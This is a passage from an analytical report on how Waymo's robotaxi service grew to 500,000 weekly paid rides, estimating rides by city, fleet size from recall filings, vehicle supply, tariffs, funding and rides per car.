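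Texas tightened its rules on May 28, 2026, two months after the 500,000 announcement. Under Senate Bill 2807, companies now need authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The conditions include a recording device, software that complies with federal law, and the ability to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, when the system fails, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) reports that the department can suspend or revoke an authorization and that it opened a public complaint process in June. By then Waymo was carrying passengers in all four Texas cities.

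Florida and Georgia had similarly permissive laws. Both let a company run cars with nobody behind the wheel if the cars were insured and could obey traffic law, and neither required a separate permit to carry passengers.

Waymo had no legal route to a commercial driverless service in New York, Massachusetts or Washington, DC. New York required a human behind the wheel, and Waymo's 2025 permit for New York City covered testing on that condition. Massachusetts had no law providing for a commercial driverless service. Washington, DC allowed testing with a human in the driver's seat but had not created a permit for carrying passengers without one. In November 2025, Wessling listed New York, Washington and Boston only as places where Waymo was testing.

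The law better explains why Waymo left some cities out than why it chose the ones it did. Nevada and Tennessee were also permissive, yet Waymo didn't open in Nashville until after the March announcement, and it still hadn't begun driverless employee trips in Las Vegas in July 2026, according to another post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Weather could also explain why Waymo left out Boston and New York. Wessling notes that none of the cities where Waymo's cars were driving themselves had regular heavy snow, which Boston and New York get. Even if the laws there had changed in 2024, Waymo might still have gone to Texas first.

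Permissive rules probably sped up the Texas and Florida launches. San Diego has mild weather, and Waymo had years of experience in California, but the company had to wait to launch there until the CPUC approved the larger California territory in August 2026. Waymo took its first San Diego riders 18 days later.

### Booking through Uber in Austin and Atlanta

A passenger in Austin or Atlanta requests a ride in Uber's app, and Uber may send either a Waymo or a human driver. Waymo is responsible for the driving and roadside help, while Uber cleans, charges and repairs the cars at the depot. In Miami, where passengers use Waymo's own app, a fleet company called Moove runs the service, according to WLRN's *Waymo is now taking on riders in Miami* (2026).

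Rides booked through Uber count toward Waymo's national total. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets* (2026) attributes the "more than 400,000" weekly trips of February 2026 to six areas, including Austin and Atlanta. But neither company regularly publishes Waymo's share of Uber trips in those two cities, so Uber's totals don't show how many rides Waymo gave there.

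The arrangement probably helped Waymo fill its cars at first, because Uber's existing customers in both cities didn't need to install a new app or wait for an invitation. But someone who wanted a Waymo couldn't count on getting one. Mawakana called this "a little bit of a crapshoot" in a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), and said Waymo had taken on partners early on because it lacked scale. The net effect on rides per car is unknown.

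Waymo plans to end its exclusive arrangement with Uber in Austin and Atlanta. It has told Uber that it will launch its own app in both cities in January 2028, which will also free Uber to offer other companies' driverless cars there (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The contract should expire in May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*). In Phoenix, where passengers could also book directly through Waymo, a three-year pilot with Uber had ended by June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*).

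### How many cars each city had

Two lists break down Waymo's fleet by city, one from before March 2026 and one from after. *Waymo Hits 2,500 Robotaxis in US, Shaping the Future of Driverless Rides*, an article on a website about carbon markets, provides the first, for November 2025. It lists 500 cars in Phoenix, 200 in Austin and about 100 in Atlanta, without citing a source. With San Francisco and Los Angeles included, its figures total between 2,300 and 2,500. S&P Global Mobility also put the national fleet at roughly 2,500 that month, though both may have used the same original figure.

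The article also divides Waymo's avoided carbon emissions by city. Phoenix accounts for 63 of 315 tons a week, or 20%, which is exactly its share of the cars (500 of 2,500), and the other cities' shares match too. Whoever made the chart evidently split the national total in proportion to fleet size, so the city figures add no information about where people rode.

The second list is Bloomberg's September 2026 table, which Herger reproduces. It lists more than 500 cars in Phoenix, more than 300 in Austin, more than 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, 100 in Dallas, more than 50 each in Houston and Orlando, and "dozens" in San Antonio. Most of the entries are minimums, like Waymo's ride milestones.

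State registrations provide a partial check. Insurance Journal reports that Waymo had registered 577 cars in Texas by late May 2026. Avride had the next most, with 317, according to The Alert Desk's *Waymo Leads Texas in Autonomous Vehicle Registrations*. If San Antonio's "dozens" means about 40, Waymo's total is nearly 90 more than the September table implies for Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio combined. The registrations probably include cars that weren't yet carrying passengers, or else the table's minimums are well below the true numbers.

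Herger uses the September fleets to estimate that Waymo might be giving around 4 million rides a month, or about 920,000 a week. The calculation starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area and scales them up by the number of cars. But 1.4 million is about the total for all of California in April 2026, including Los Angeles. Dividing it by the 2,100 cars in both regions, rather than the Bay Area's 1,200, lowers the national estimate to about 2.5 million a month, or some 580,000 a week. The mistake would more than double the estimated rides outside California.

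### Estimates for March 2026

The table below estimates each city's weekly rides from its number of cars, at 15, 20 and 25 rides per car per day. For March 2026, it assumes that Phoenix still had 500 cars, that Austin and Atlanta had fleets halfway between their sizes in the two lists, and that Miami had half its September fleet. It also assumes 40 cars in each of the four newest cities, because a Waymo spokesperson spoke of "dozens" in Houston at the launch, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

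| City | Cars, Nov. 2025 | Cars, Sept. 2026 | Cars assumed, March 2026 | Rides a week at 15 a day | At 20 a day | At 25 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 500 | More than 500 | 500 | 52,500 | 70,000 | 87,500 |
| Austin | 200 | More than 300 | 250 | 26,300 | 35,000 | 43,800 |
| Atlanta | About 100 | More than 200 | 150 | 15,800 | 21,000 | 26,300 |
| Miami | Not open | More than 200 | 100 | 10,500 | 14,000 | 17,500 |
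| Dallas | Not open | 100 | 40 | 4,200 | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| Houston | Not open | More than 50 | 40 | 4,200 | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| Orlando | Not open | More than 50 | 40 | 4,200 | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| San Antonio | Not open | Dozens | 40 | 4,200 | 5,600 | 7,000 |
| All eight | 800 | About 1,440 | 1,160 | 121,800 | 162,400 | 203,000 |

The actual total of about 192,000 weekly rides falls between the last two columns. With the assumed 1,160 cars, that is nearly 24 rides per car per day, roughly the same as the nationwide average for 500,000 weekly rides on some 3,000 cars. The November fleets alone would have needed an improbable 34 rides per car per day, and the September fleets only 19. The assumed fleet is therefore plausible, but a larger fleet with fewer rides per car would fit the total equally well.

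If all 1,160 cars were equally busy, Phoenix provided about 83,000 of the 192,000 weekly rides, Austin 41,000, Atlanta 25,000, Miami 17,000, and the four newest cities 26,000 together. The estimates for Miami and the four newest cities are more likely too high than too low, because only invited riders could book there and each car probably got fewer requests than in Phoenix, where anyone could book.

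### What the mileage adds

Waymo publishes cumulative driverless miles for its larger cities, so the difference between two totals shows how far its cars drove in between. Phoenix's total rose from 68.6 million miles at the end of December 2025 to 80.6 million at the end of March 2026, a gain of 11.9 million. Austin's rose from 10.7 million to 15.8 million over the same quarter, a gain of 5.1 million.

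Atlanta's driverless miles for the first quarter of 2026 can only be estimated, because the December figures leave the city out. Atlanta had more than 5.4 million driverless miles by the end of March, after about nine months of service, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of June 24. That averages about 1.8 million a quarter. Based on Waymo's June total, the city added another 3.2 million between April and June. Because the fleet was growing, the first-quarter figure was probably between those two numbers, perhaps 2.5 million.

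On those figures, Phoenix accounts for 61% of the miles in the three cities, Austin for 26% and Atlanta for 13%. The November fleet counts give almost the same proportions (63%, 25% and 13%). This match makes the carbon-market article's city figures more credible, although they had no visible source.

Turning miles into rides is harder. Waymo's cars in California drove 27.5 million driverless miles in the first quarter and gave 3.9 million rides, or about 7 miles per ride, including miles without passengers. At that rate, Phoenix would have had 132,000 weekly rides and Austin 56,000, leaving only 4,000 of the 192,000 for the other six cities. Cars in Phoenix and Austin must drive farther per ride than those in California, as expected in such spread-out places.

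Nine miles per ride is a guess, but it leaves a more believable remainder. The next table compares the resulting estimates with those based on cars.

| City | Estimated rides a week, from cars | Estimated rides a week, from miles |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 83,000 | 103,000 |
| Austin | 41,000 | 44,000 |
| Atlanta | 25,000 | 22,000 |
| Miami and the four newest cities | 43,000 | 24,000 |

The two methods give fairly similar estimates for Austin and Atlanta. They differ most on Phoenix and the cities that opened in 2026, where the mileage estimate is probably more accurate because it doesn't assume that cars in newly opened cities were as busy as those in Phoenix. Its weakness is that it assumes a ride in Atlanta requires the same mileage as one in Phoenix.

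By either method, Phoenix was the largest source of both rides and growth outside California. It added between 54,000 and 85,000 weekly rides over the period, or 12% to 19% of the national increase of 450,000. The seven new cities together added about 109,000 by car count or 89,000 by miles, which is 24% or 20% of the increase. If Phoenix's cars averaged only 15 rides a day each, the new cities' share would rise to 31%, but the mileage makes a rate that low unlikely.

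Waymo's Phoenix service had largely stopped growing before March 2026. Its cars had driven 46.4 million driverless miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz. Measured from that total, they averaged 11.1 million miles a quarter in the second half of 2025, then drove 11.9 million and 11.6 million in the next two quarters. Austin's mileage rose more over the same period, from an average of 3.8 million a quarter in late 2025 to 5.1 million and then 5.3 million. By early 2026, growth outside California came mainly from the new cities, though Phoenix had contributed more than any of them to the rise since May 2024.

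### Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando

The four newest cities could have contributed only in the last 30 days of the 98-week rise. Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 rides a week before they opened, so at least 350,000 of the 450,000 added weekly rides, or 78%, came from elsewhere. The four cities could have added at most the other 100,000, and part of that came from growth in California.

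If the press figure of 450,000 for December 2025 is right, the limit is much lower, because weekly rides outside California would have grown by only 26,000 between December and March. That growth includes Miami, which opened in the same months. Unless rides in Phoenix, Austin or Atlanta fell, the four cities and Miami together could have added no more than 26,000 weekly rides, or 6% of the rise from 50,000 to 500,000.

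Miami probably accounted for a good part of these rides. WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026) reports about 100,000 rides there between the January launch and mid-April, or some 8,400 a week. That figure may be a count of riders instead. Waymo's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* (2026) reports more than 150,000 riders in Miami and Orlando, and WKMG's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026) puts more than 60,000 of those in Orlando. That leaves about 90,000 riders in Miami, which is close to WLRN's figure of 100,000 rides.

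Rider counts are a poor substitute for ride counts. Orlando's 60,000 riders over 50 days of invitations average 1,200 a day. With 50 cars, each car would have carried 24 new people a day even if nobody rode twice, which is a lot for a service that admitted customers in batches. Waymo may count companions as well as the person who booked, or everyone it admitted, whether or not they took a trip. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) post of August 4 reported nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas, and its *From the road* (2026) Houston announcement reported more than 100,000 there by August 20. The same uncertainty applies to both figures.

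If Miami had about 8,400 weekly rides in March, about 18,000 remain for Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. That is 4% of the national increase and amounts to about 16 rides a day for each of 160 cars, a reasonable figure for their first month. Even if the four cities had used all of the roughly 240 cars they had in September, at 25 rides a day each, they would have provided 42,000 rides a week, less than a tenth of the increase.

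Waymo presented these launches as preparation for later growth. In *Ready to Ride* (2026), Mawakana called the four cities critical to the company's plans as it prepared to "lay groundwork for service in 20+ cities".

### Press accounts of the rise

Some coverage of the March milestone attributed most of the growth to the new cities. In *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, Oh credited "a rapid expansion to new markets" for the growth from 50,000 rides and named all seven cities. Levin was more cautious, writing only that expansion into new territory "has helped".

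Levin's wording fits the evidence much better. Without the seven new cities, Waymo would still have had an estimated 390,000 to 410,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, about eight times the May 2024 figure. Austin, which had been open for a year, and Atlanta, open for nine months, account for most of the difference. Oh's list gives San Antonio the same weight as Austin, although Austin probably had several times as many rides.

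This subtraction may understate how many rides could have been added without the new cities, because Waymo could have used the roughly 660 cars assumed for them elsewhere. At 20 rides a day each, those cars could have given another 92,000 weekly rides in California and Phoenix, if enough people there wanted them. In that case, the total depends more on how many cars Waymo had for all ten cities than on the number of new cities.

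## How the fleet grew from about 700 cars to more than 3,000

In early June 2024, about four weeks after it announced 50,000 weekly rides, Waymo had 672 cars that could drive without a human at the wheel. By March 26, 2026, when it announced 500,000 weekly rides, it had about 3,700 such cars, of which perhaps 3,000 were carrying paying passengers. The fleet grew about five and a half times while rides grew tenfold. If each car had kept giving as many rides as in 2024, the larger fleet would have given about 274,000 rides a week.

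### What a recall count includes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed after one of its cars hit a utility pole in Phoenix, counts 672 cars. Waymo recalled the driving system rather than the car. The count includes every vehicle "capable of driverless operation" that had the old software and map, and excludes cars that could run only with a human at the wheel. Waymo did not have to estimate the number, because it owns all the cars and knows which software each one runs.

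That definition includes taxis in service, cars used to test new software, and cars that carry only employees in cities where the service hasn't opened yet, so the count is higher than the number of taxis in service.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars that ran a software version the company began replacing on November 5, 2025. S&P Global Mobility put the robotaxi fleet at roughly 2,500 that month, nearly a fifth lower. Some of the cars left out of the lower count were probably in Miami and the four other cities where Waymo was starting employee trips, though the 2,500 may also have been a rounded figure that was already out of date. If the same proportion of cars was in passenger service in March 2026, the service fleet was about 3,000, the figure used in the earlier estimate of nearly 24 rides per car per day.

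Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), dated May 12, 2025, covers 1,212 cars, but only those with software older than the release of November 7, 2024. The number therefore describes the fleet six months before the filing. By May 2025, Waymo had more than 1,500 cars in service, according to its *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*, so using 1,212 as the May figure would understate the fleet by about a fifth.

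In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December 2025 recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than Waymo originally recalled. Waymo may have retired some of the cars in between.

### The counts in order

Three more filings help fill in the series. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) goes back to the end of 2023, before the tenfold rise began. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is the closest in date to the 500,000 announcement and the first to include the sixth-generation driving system, which the Ojai carries. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers only fifth-generation cars that could use freeways without a human at the wheel. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026)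 provides a press figure of 4,000 for October 2026.

Where the date is known, the table dates each recall's vehicle count to the software or operating change that determined which vehicles were included, instead of to the day Waymo filed the recall.

| Date of the count | Cars | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2023 | 444 | Driverless-capable cars | Waymo, recall filed February 2024 |
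| June 4, 2024 | 672 | Driverless-capable cars | Waymo, recall filed June 2024 |
| November 7, 2024 | 1,212 | Driverless-capable cars | Waymo, recall filed May 2025 |
| May 2025 | More than 1,500 | Cars in service in four cities | Waymo, announcement |
| November 2025 | About 2,500 | Robotaxi fleet | S&P Global Mobility |
| November 5, 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless-capable cars | Waymo, recall filed December 2025 |
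| April 20, 2026 | 3,791 | Driverless-capable cars, both generations | Waymo, recall filed May 2026 |
| May 19, 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to use freeways | Waymo, report of July 2026 |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 | Current fleet | DiMauro |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | All driverless cars, both generations | Rivers |

The estimate of 3,700 for March 26, 2026 assumes that the fleet grew evenly between the counts of November 5 and April 20.

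The next table calculates growth rates using only the recall counts that cover the whole driverless-capable fleet, so that the counts are comparable. The increases are net of any cars Waymo retired.

| Interval | Cars added | Weeks | Cars added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2023 to June 4, 2024 | 228 | 24 | 10 |
| June 4 to November 7, 2024 | 540 | 22 | 24 |
| November 7, 2024 to November 5, 2025 | 1,855 | 52 | 36 |
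| November 5, 2025 to April 20, 2026 | 724 | 24 | 31 |
| April 20 to mid-November 2026 | 697 | 30 | 23 |

From June 2024 on, Waymo added between 23 and 36 cars a week. Weekly rides grew in a nearly straight line, which suggested that the fleet was growing steadily. The car counts are better evidence of this because they come from separate records. The match isn't exact, since the fleet grew fastest in 2025 and then slowed, and the ride milestones are too coarse to show whether rides did the same.

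Growth was also faster in the second half of that year than the average suggests. S&P's figures of 1,500 cars in May and 2,500 in November imply a gain of about 38 cars a week. At that rate, Waymo added about 500 cars nationwide during the roughly 13 weeks that autumn in which California gained 98,000 weekly rides. At 20 rides per car per day, 500 cars could provide 70,000 rides a week, but some of them went to other states. New cars can therefore account for a good part of California's increase, though existing cars must have become busier as well.

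Waymo's ride growth slowed over the winter even though finished cars kept arriving. Between early November 2025 and late March 2026, the fleet grew by about 615 cars, which could have provided another 86,000 rides a week at 20 rides per car per day. California gained only 10,600 weekly rides between November and March, and the rest of the country gained about 26,000 from December, if the press figure for that month is right. Perhaps 260 of the new cars were in Miami and the four newest cities, where only invited riders could book, but that leaves about 350 others.

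### How a Jaguar becomes a taxi

The paid rides in the March 2026 figure were almost certainly all in the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV. Waymo bought the cars complete and added its fifth-generation system of computers and sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses).

Waymo does this work in Mesa, a suburb of Phoenix, in a 239,000-square-foot plant it runs with Magna, a Canadian company that makes cars and parts for other brands. Once the equipment is installed, staff must validate the system and commission the car before it can carry passengers. Waymo reported in 2025 that new procedures at the end of the line had greatly reduced the time and cost of this step. A car meant for Phoenix can drive itself out of the factory and pick up its first passenger within 30 minutes. Cars for other cities go to a local depot and can enter service within hours of arriving.

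If the usual delay is that short, few cars should be waiting to enter service after leaving the factory, so most of the difference between the recall counts and the service fleet must have other causes, such as testing. But Waymo was describing what the plant can do, and the usual delay may be longer.

According to the same announcement, Waymo had received its last Jaguar earlier in 2025 and planned to turn over 2,000 more I-Paces into robotaxis by the end of 2026. Together with the 1,500 already in service, that would make more than 3,500. Waymo had 3,871 fifth-generation cars by May 19, 2026, so it seems to have finished the planned number at least seven months early, even allowing for test cars, which the 1,500 excluded.

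The plant was still producing far below its planned capacity. Waymo expects it to build "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year when fully running, with an automated assembly line to come. The fleet grew by 1,855 cars in the year to November 2025, which is less than a tenth of that capacity even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000.

### From the I-Pace to the Ojai

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in December 2024. From early 2025, Waymo was therefore drawing on a fixed stock of cars. That stock was enough for the service to reach 500,000 weekly rides in March 2026. It had probably almost run out by then, because the 3,871 cars Waymo had in May 2026 were already more than the 2025 plan implied.

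In 2021 Waymo announced a partnership with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, for a successor to the Jaguar I-Pace. The encyclopedia article *Waymo Ojai* says production of the base van began in December 2024, the month I-Pace production ended. The van has four seats, and its sixth-generation driving system uses fewer sensors than the Jaguar's to reduce its cost. In its 2025 announcement, Waymo expected to begin fitting the new system in Mesa that year. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported that the first public rides took place on May 28, 2026, for selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

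The Ojai therefore contributed nothing to the tenfold rise, but it was important to the fleet's later growth. If Waymo neither added nor retired any Jaguars after May 19, the fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026 included about 620 Ojais. That estimate is consistent with the earlier figures in newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026), which were just over 100 Ojais in May and more than 300 carrying passengers in early August.

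The same article cites shipping records, which ImportGenius analyzed for Forbes, showing that more than 3,200 base vans had come through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, over 2,600 of them in 2026. This is a minimum, because ImportGenius counted only documents that named Zeekr or the model. Observers saw more than 500 vans at the Mesa plant in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis*. Subtracting those and the 300 in service leaves about 2,400 vans unaccounted for, presumably in storage, in transit or in testing. The number of Jaguars limited the fleet in 2025, but by August 2026 Waymo had thousands of vehicles and was short of something else, whether finished conversions, permission to charge or enough riders to justify more cars.

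A third model, Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5, is on the way. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of them for Waymo. Herger notes that people have spotted very few so far.

### Tariffs, federal rules and free rides

The van Waymo was waiting for from China became expensive to buy in 2024, when the Biden administration raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, on top of the ordinary import duty. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) gives the current rate as 102.5%, while Forbes estimates 127.5%, a figure Electrek repeats.

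On a van priced at about $38,500, the lower rate adds about $39,000 and the higher one $49,000. CleanTechnica adds roughly $25,000 for Waymo's equipment, which brings the total to between $103,000 and $113,000 before installation. That is within Herger's range of $98,000 to $115,000, and a finished I-Pace costs an estimated $200,000. If these outside estimates are roughly right, the Ojai is cheaper than the I-Pace it replaces, even with the tariff. The duty on the 5,100 vans Waymo reportedly plans to have imported by the end of 2026 would then come to between $200 million and $250 million, though there is little sign that the tariff has made the fleet smaller.

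A ban would be more serious. The US Commerce Department has a rule, in force for 2027, against Chinese technology in connected vehicles, meaning cars that exchange data with the outside world. According to Gadget Review's *Meet Ojai, Waymo’s New Chinese-Made Robotaxi*, Waymo says that Zeekr ships only "non-connected base vehicles" and that Waymo installs all the autonomous systems in Arizona. This argument depends on regulators continuing to treat the van and its electronics as separate products. Waymo may have rushed imports in 2026 in case regulators changed their minds, or it may simply have needed vans. Neither the Chinese tariff nor the rule on Chinese technology would apply to the Ioniq 5.

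The CPUC's delay was a smaller obstacle, because it only kept Waymo from charging for Ojai rides in California until the approval on August 14, 2026, 78 days after the first public rides. In July, Ars Technica wrote that the free rides might last until the end of September or longer. Five days after the approval, Waymo opened the vans to everyone in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

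The free period can't have kept many rides out of the paid count. At 20 rides a day each, 300 vans would give 42,000 rides a week, and the true number was surely lower, because only selected riders could book and some of the vans were in Phoenix, where the California restriction didn't apply. The free period may have reduced paid rides more by slowing the rollout. Waymo had little reason to hurry vans onto California's streets while it couldn't charge for rides in them there, which could be part of why so many were still in storage in August.

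### Who paid for the cars

Investors' money has let Waymo grow without having to cover the cost from fares. In 2024 Alphabet committed $5 billion to the company over several years, and Waymo closed a $5.6 billion funding round that Alphabet led. The two sums may overlap. In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, at a valuation of $126 billion, from a group led by the investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia, with Alphabet remaining the majority investor (Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*).

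In October 2026 Waymo borrowed money for the first time. PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the $5 billion loan (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). The interest rate is reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*). On the full $5 billion, that margin alone would cost about $263 million a year, or 70% of Other Bets' revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

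Earlier funding must have paid for most of the tenfold rise, because the $16 billion arrived only seven weeks before the 500,000 announcement. Waymo already had the vehicles by then, and had owned its last Jaguar for about a year. The new investment could have helped pay for depots, staff and fitting out the remaining cars in those seven weeks.

Cars also account for less of Waymo's spending than these sums suggest. Waymo added about 3,000 cars between June 2024 and March 2026. At $200,000 each, they cost about $600 million, roughly a tenth of the 2024 round. The rest of Waymo's spending goes to engineers, depots, chargers, cleaning, remote staff and other expenses that are harder to count. These figures give little reason to think the fleet would have grown faster with more money. In 2025, the fixed number of Jaguars and the speed of the Mesa plant limited growth more than money did.

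Waymo's losses are not public because Alphabet reports only a combined result for Other Bets. Waymo needed to raise $21 billion in one year, which strongly suggests that it spends well beyond its income, though the amount could also reflect the cost of a much larger fleet that hasn't started earning. S&P Global Mobility considered profits uncertain across the industry until operators can spread their fixed costs over many more rides.

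### The plan for 8,000 and 20,000 cars

Semafor reported on October 19, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Waymo intends to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, 2026).

The first target, 8,000 cars by December 31, looks out of reach. Waymo had 4,488 cars in mid-November and would have to add about 530 a week, but since April it had been adding 23 a week. Semafor's figure of 4,000 in October and the recall count of 4,488 a month later probably don't measure the same thing. If they did, Waymo would have added more than 100 cars a week between them. But the 4,000 is a round number and may cover only cars in service, and Herger, writing a day after the Semafor report, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500.

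Waymo could still have 8,000 vehicles by the new year. The 5,100 vans it expects to have imported and the roughly 3,900 Jaguars add up to about 9,000. But Waymo would meet the target only by counting vans that are still waiting for their sensors and can't give rides.

The required pace is less extreme for 2027. To grow from 4,488 cars to 20,000 by the end of that year, Waymo would need to add about 264 a week, more than seven times its pace in the year to November 2025, its fastest so far. That is about 13,700 cars a year, which is within the capacity Waymo claims for its Mesa plant but far more than the plant has ever produced. At the older pace, the fleet would reach about 6,600 by the end of 2027. Money is unlikely to be the problem, because at the estimated cost of an Ojai, another 15,500 cars would cost between $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion, about a third of the new loan. Stumpf points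 instead to the people and places that each additional car requires, such as remote operators and depot workers who clean and charge it.

The shortfall in cars is also one reason 1 million weekly rides by the end of 2026 is so unlikely. Reaching that target would require about 18 rides per car per day with 8,000 cars, or about 32 with 4,488. The whole driverless-capable fleet averaged 19 in March.

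## How many rides each car gives

Waymo's cars each averaged about 11 paid rides a day in May 2024 and about 19 in March 2026. These averages are weekly rides divided by the number of cars and by seven days: 50,000 ÷ (672 × 7) = 10.6, and 500,000 ÷ (3,700 × 7) = 19.3.

These averages use the recall counts, which include test cars. With only the cars in passenger service, the March 2026 average was nearly 24.

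### Rides per car at each milestone

The table below uses both kinds of fleet count. Waymo's recall filings rarely have the same dates as its ride milestones, so most of the driverless-capable figures are estimates based on an assumption of steady growth between two filings. The lower fleet figure for April 2025 is based on the assumption that the same proportion of cars was in service as in November 2025.

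| Date | Paid rides a week | Driverless-capable cars | Rides per car per day | Cars in service | Rides per car in service per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 672 | 11 | No count | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 940 | 15 | No count | – |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 1,180 | 18 | No count | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 1,850 to 2,050 | 17 to 19 | 1,500 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 (press reports) | 3,200 | 20 | 2,600 | 25 |
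| March 2026 | 500,000 | 3,700 | 19 | 3,000 | 24 |

Daily rides per driverless-capable car rose by between 60% and 80% from May 2024 to April 2025. Dividing the May 2024 rides by 672 cars gives 10.6 a day, and dividing the April 2025 rides by Waymo's announced 1,500 cars gives 23.8, which is more than double. That comparison overstates the increase because the 672 included test cars and the 1,500 did not.

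Most of that increase came early. Waymo's weekly rides doubled between May and August 2024, while its fleet grew by less than 50%. By the end of October, each car gave about 18 rides a day, close to the March 2026 figure.

### Splitting the tenfold rise

Between the two milestones, the fleet grew about 5.5-fold and rides per car grew about 1.8-fold, which together multiplied weekly rides by roughly 10. Of the 450,000 added weekly rides, Waymo would have gained about 224,000 if only the fleet had grown and about 41,000 if only rides per car had grown. The remaining 185,000 required both, because they are the extra rides that the additional cars gave by being busier than cars were in 2024.

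Logarithms can divide that remainder between fleet growth and growth in rides per car, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. In base 10, the logarithm of the tenfold rise in rides is 1, of which fleet growth contributes about 0.74 and growth in rides per car about 0.26. By this method, the larger fleet accounts for about 74% of the rise and busier cars for about 26%.

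The split is a convention, but a useful one. It doesn't depend on which factor one changes first, and it treats a doubling of the fleet and a doubling of rides per car as equally important. It does depend on the fleet counts:

| Fleet in spring 2024 and March 2026 | Growth in fleet | Growth in rides per car | Share from fleet | Share from rides per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 672 and 3,700 driverless-capable cars | 5.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 74% | 26% |
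| The same, with 640 cars on May 9, 2024 | 5.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 76% | 24% |
| 605 and 3,000 cars in service | 5.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 70% | 30% |
| 672 and 3,067 driverless-capable cars | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 66% | 34% |

The second row allows for the cars Waymo probably added between the ride milestone of May 9 and the fleet count of June 4. The third row assumes that 90% of the driverless-capable fleet was in service in 2024, a higher proportion than later because Waymo was testing in fewer new cities in 2024. The last row uses a count from November 2025, which was almost five months old when Waymo announced 500,000 rides. The fleet's share was therefore probably between 70% and 76%.

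Rides per car grew mostly in the first five months. From May to October 2024, weekly rides tripled. By the same method, the fleet accounted for 51% of that growth and rides per car for 49%. From October 2024 to March 2026, weekly rides grew 3.3-fold, and the fleet accounted for 94% of the growth. The other 6% may be a rounding effect. If "more than 150,000" in October 2024 meant 160,000, rides per car didn't increase over the following 17 months.

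### Were cars getting busier in early 2026?

TechCrunch read the March 2026 milestone as a sign that Waymo was getting more rides out of each car. That seems right if the fleet stayed at 3,067 cars, the recall count, throughout the winter. *Waymo Robotaxi Surges to 450,000 Weekly Paid Rides* (McKanna, 2025) gives the December figure as 450,000, or about 21 rides per car per day. With the same fleet, 500,000 weekly rides would be about 23 per car per day.

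The fleet grew by about 615 cars between early November 2025 and late March 2026. Based on a fleet estimate for each date, the average was 20 rides per car per day in December and 19 in March, so each car was giving about as many rides as before, or slightly fewer.

If Waymo's weekly count had still been close to 400,000 in early February, daily rides per car would have risen in seven weeks from fewer than 17 to 19. California's trip totals make that count unlikely, and so does the average wait between rides there, which barely changed from 18.8 minutes in February to 18.1 in March.

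### Checking the figures in California

California provides a separate test of rides per car because the state publishes exact trip totals and several counts of Waymo's cars there. The counts differ in which cars they include.

Platform Aeronaut found 320 vehicle identifiers in Waymo's CPUC filing for March to May 2024. It treats such counts as minimums because Waymo can redact identifiers. For example, it found 154 in the previous quarter's filing, although Waymo had reported 250 cars on San Francisco's roads in August 2023.

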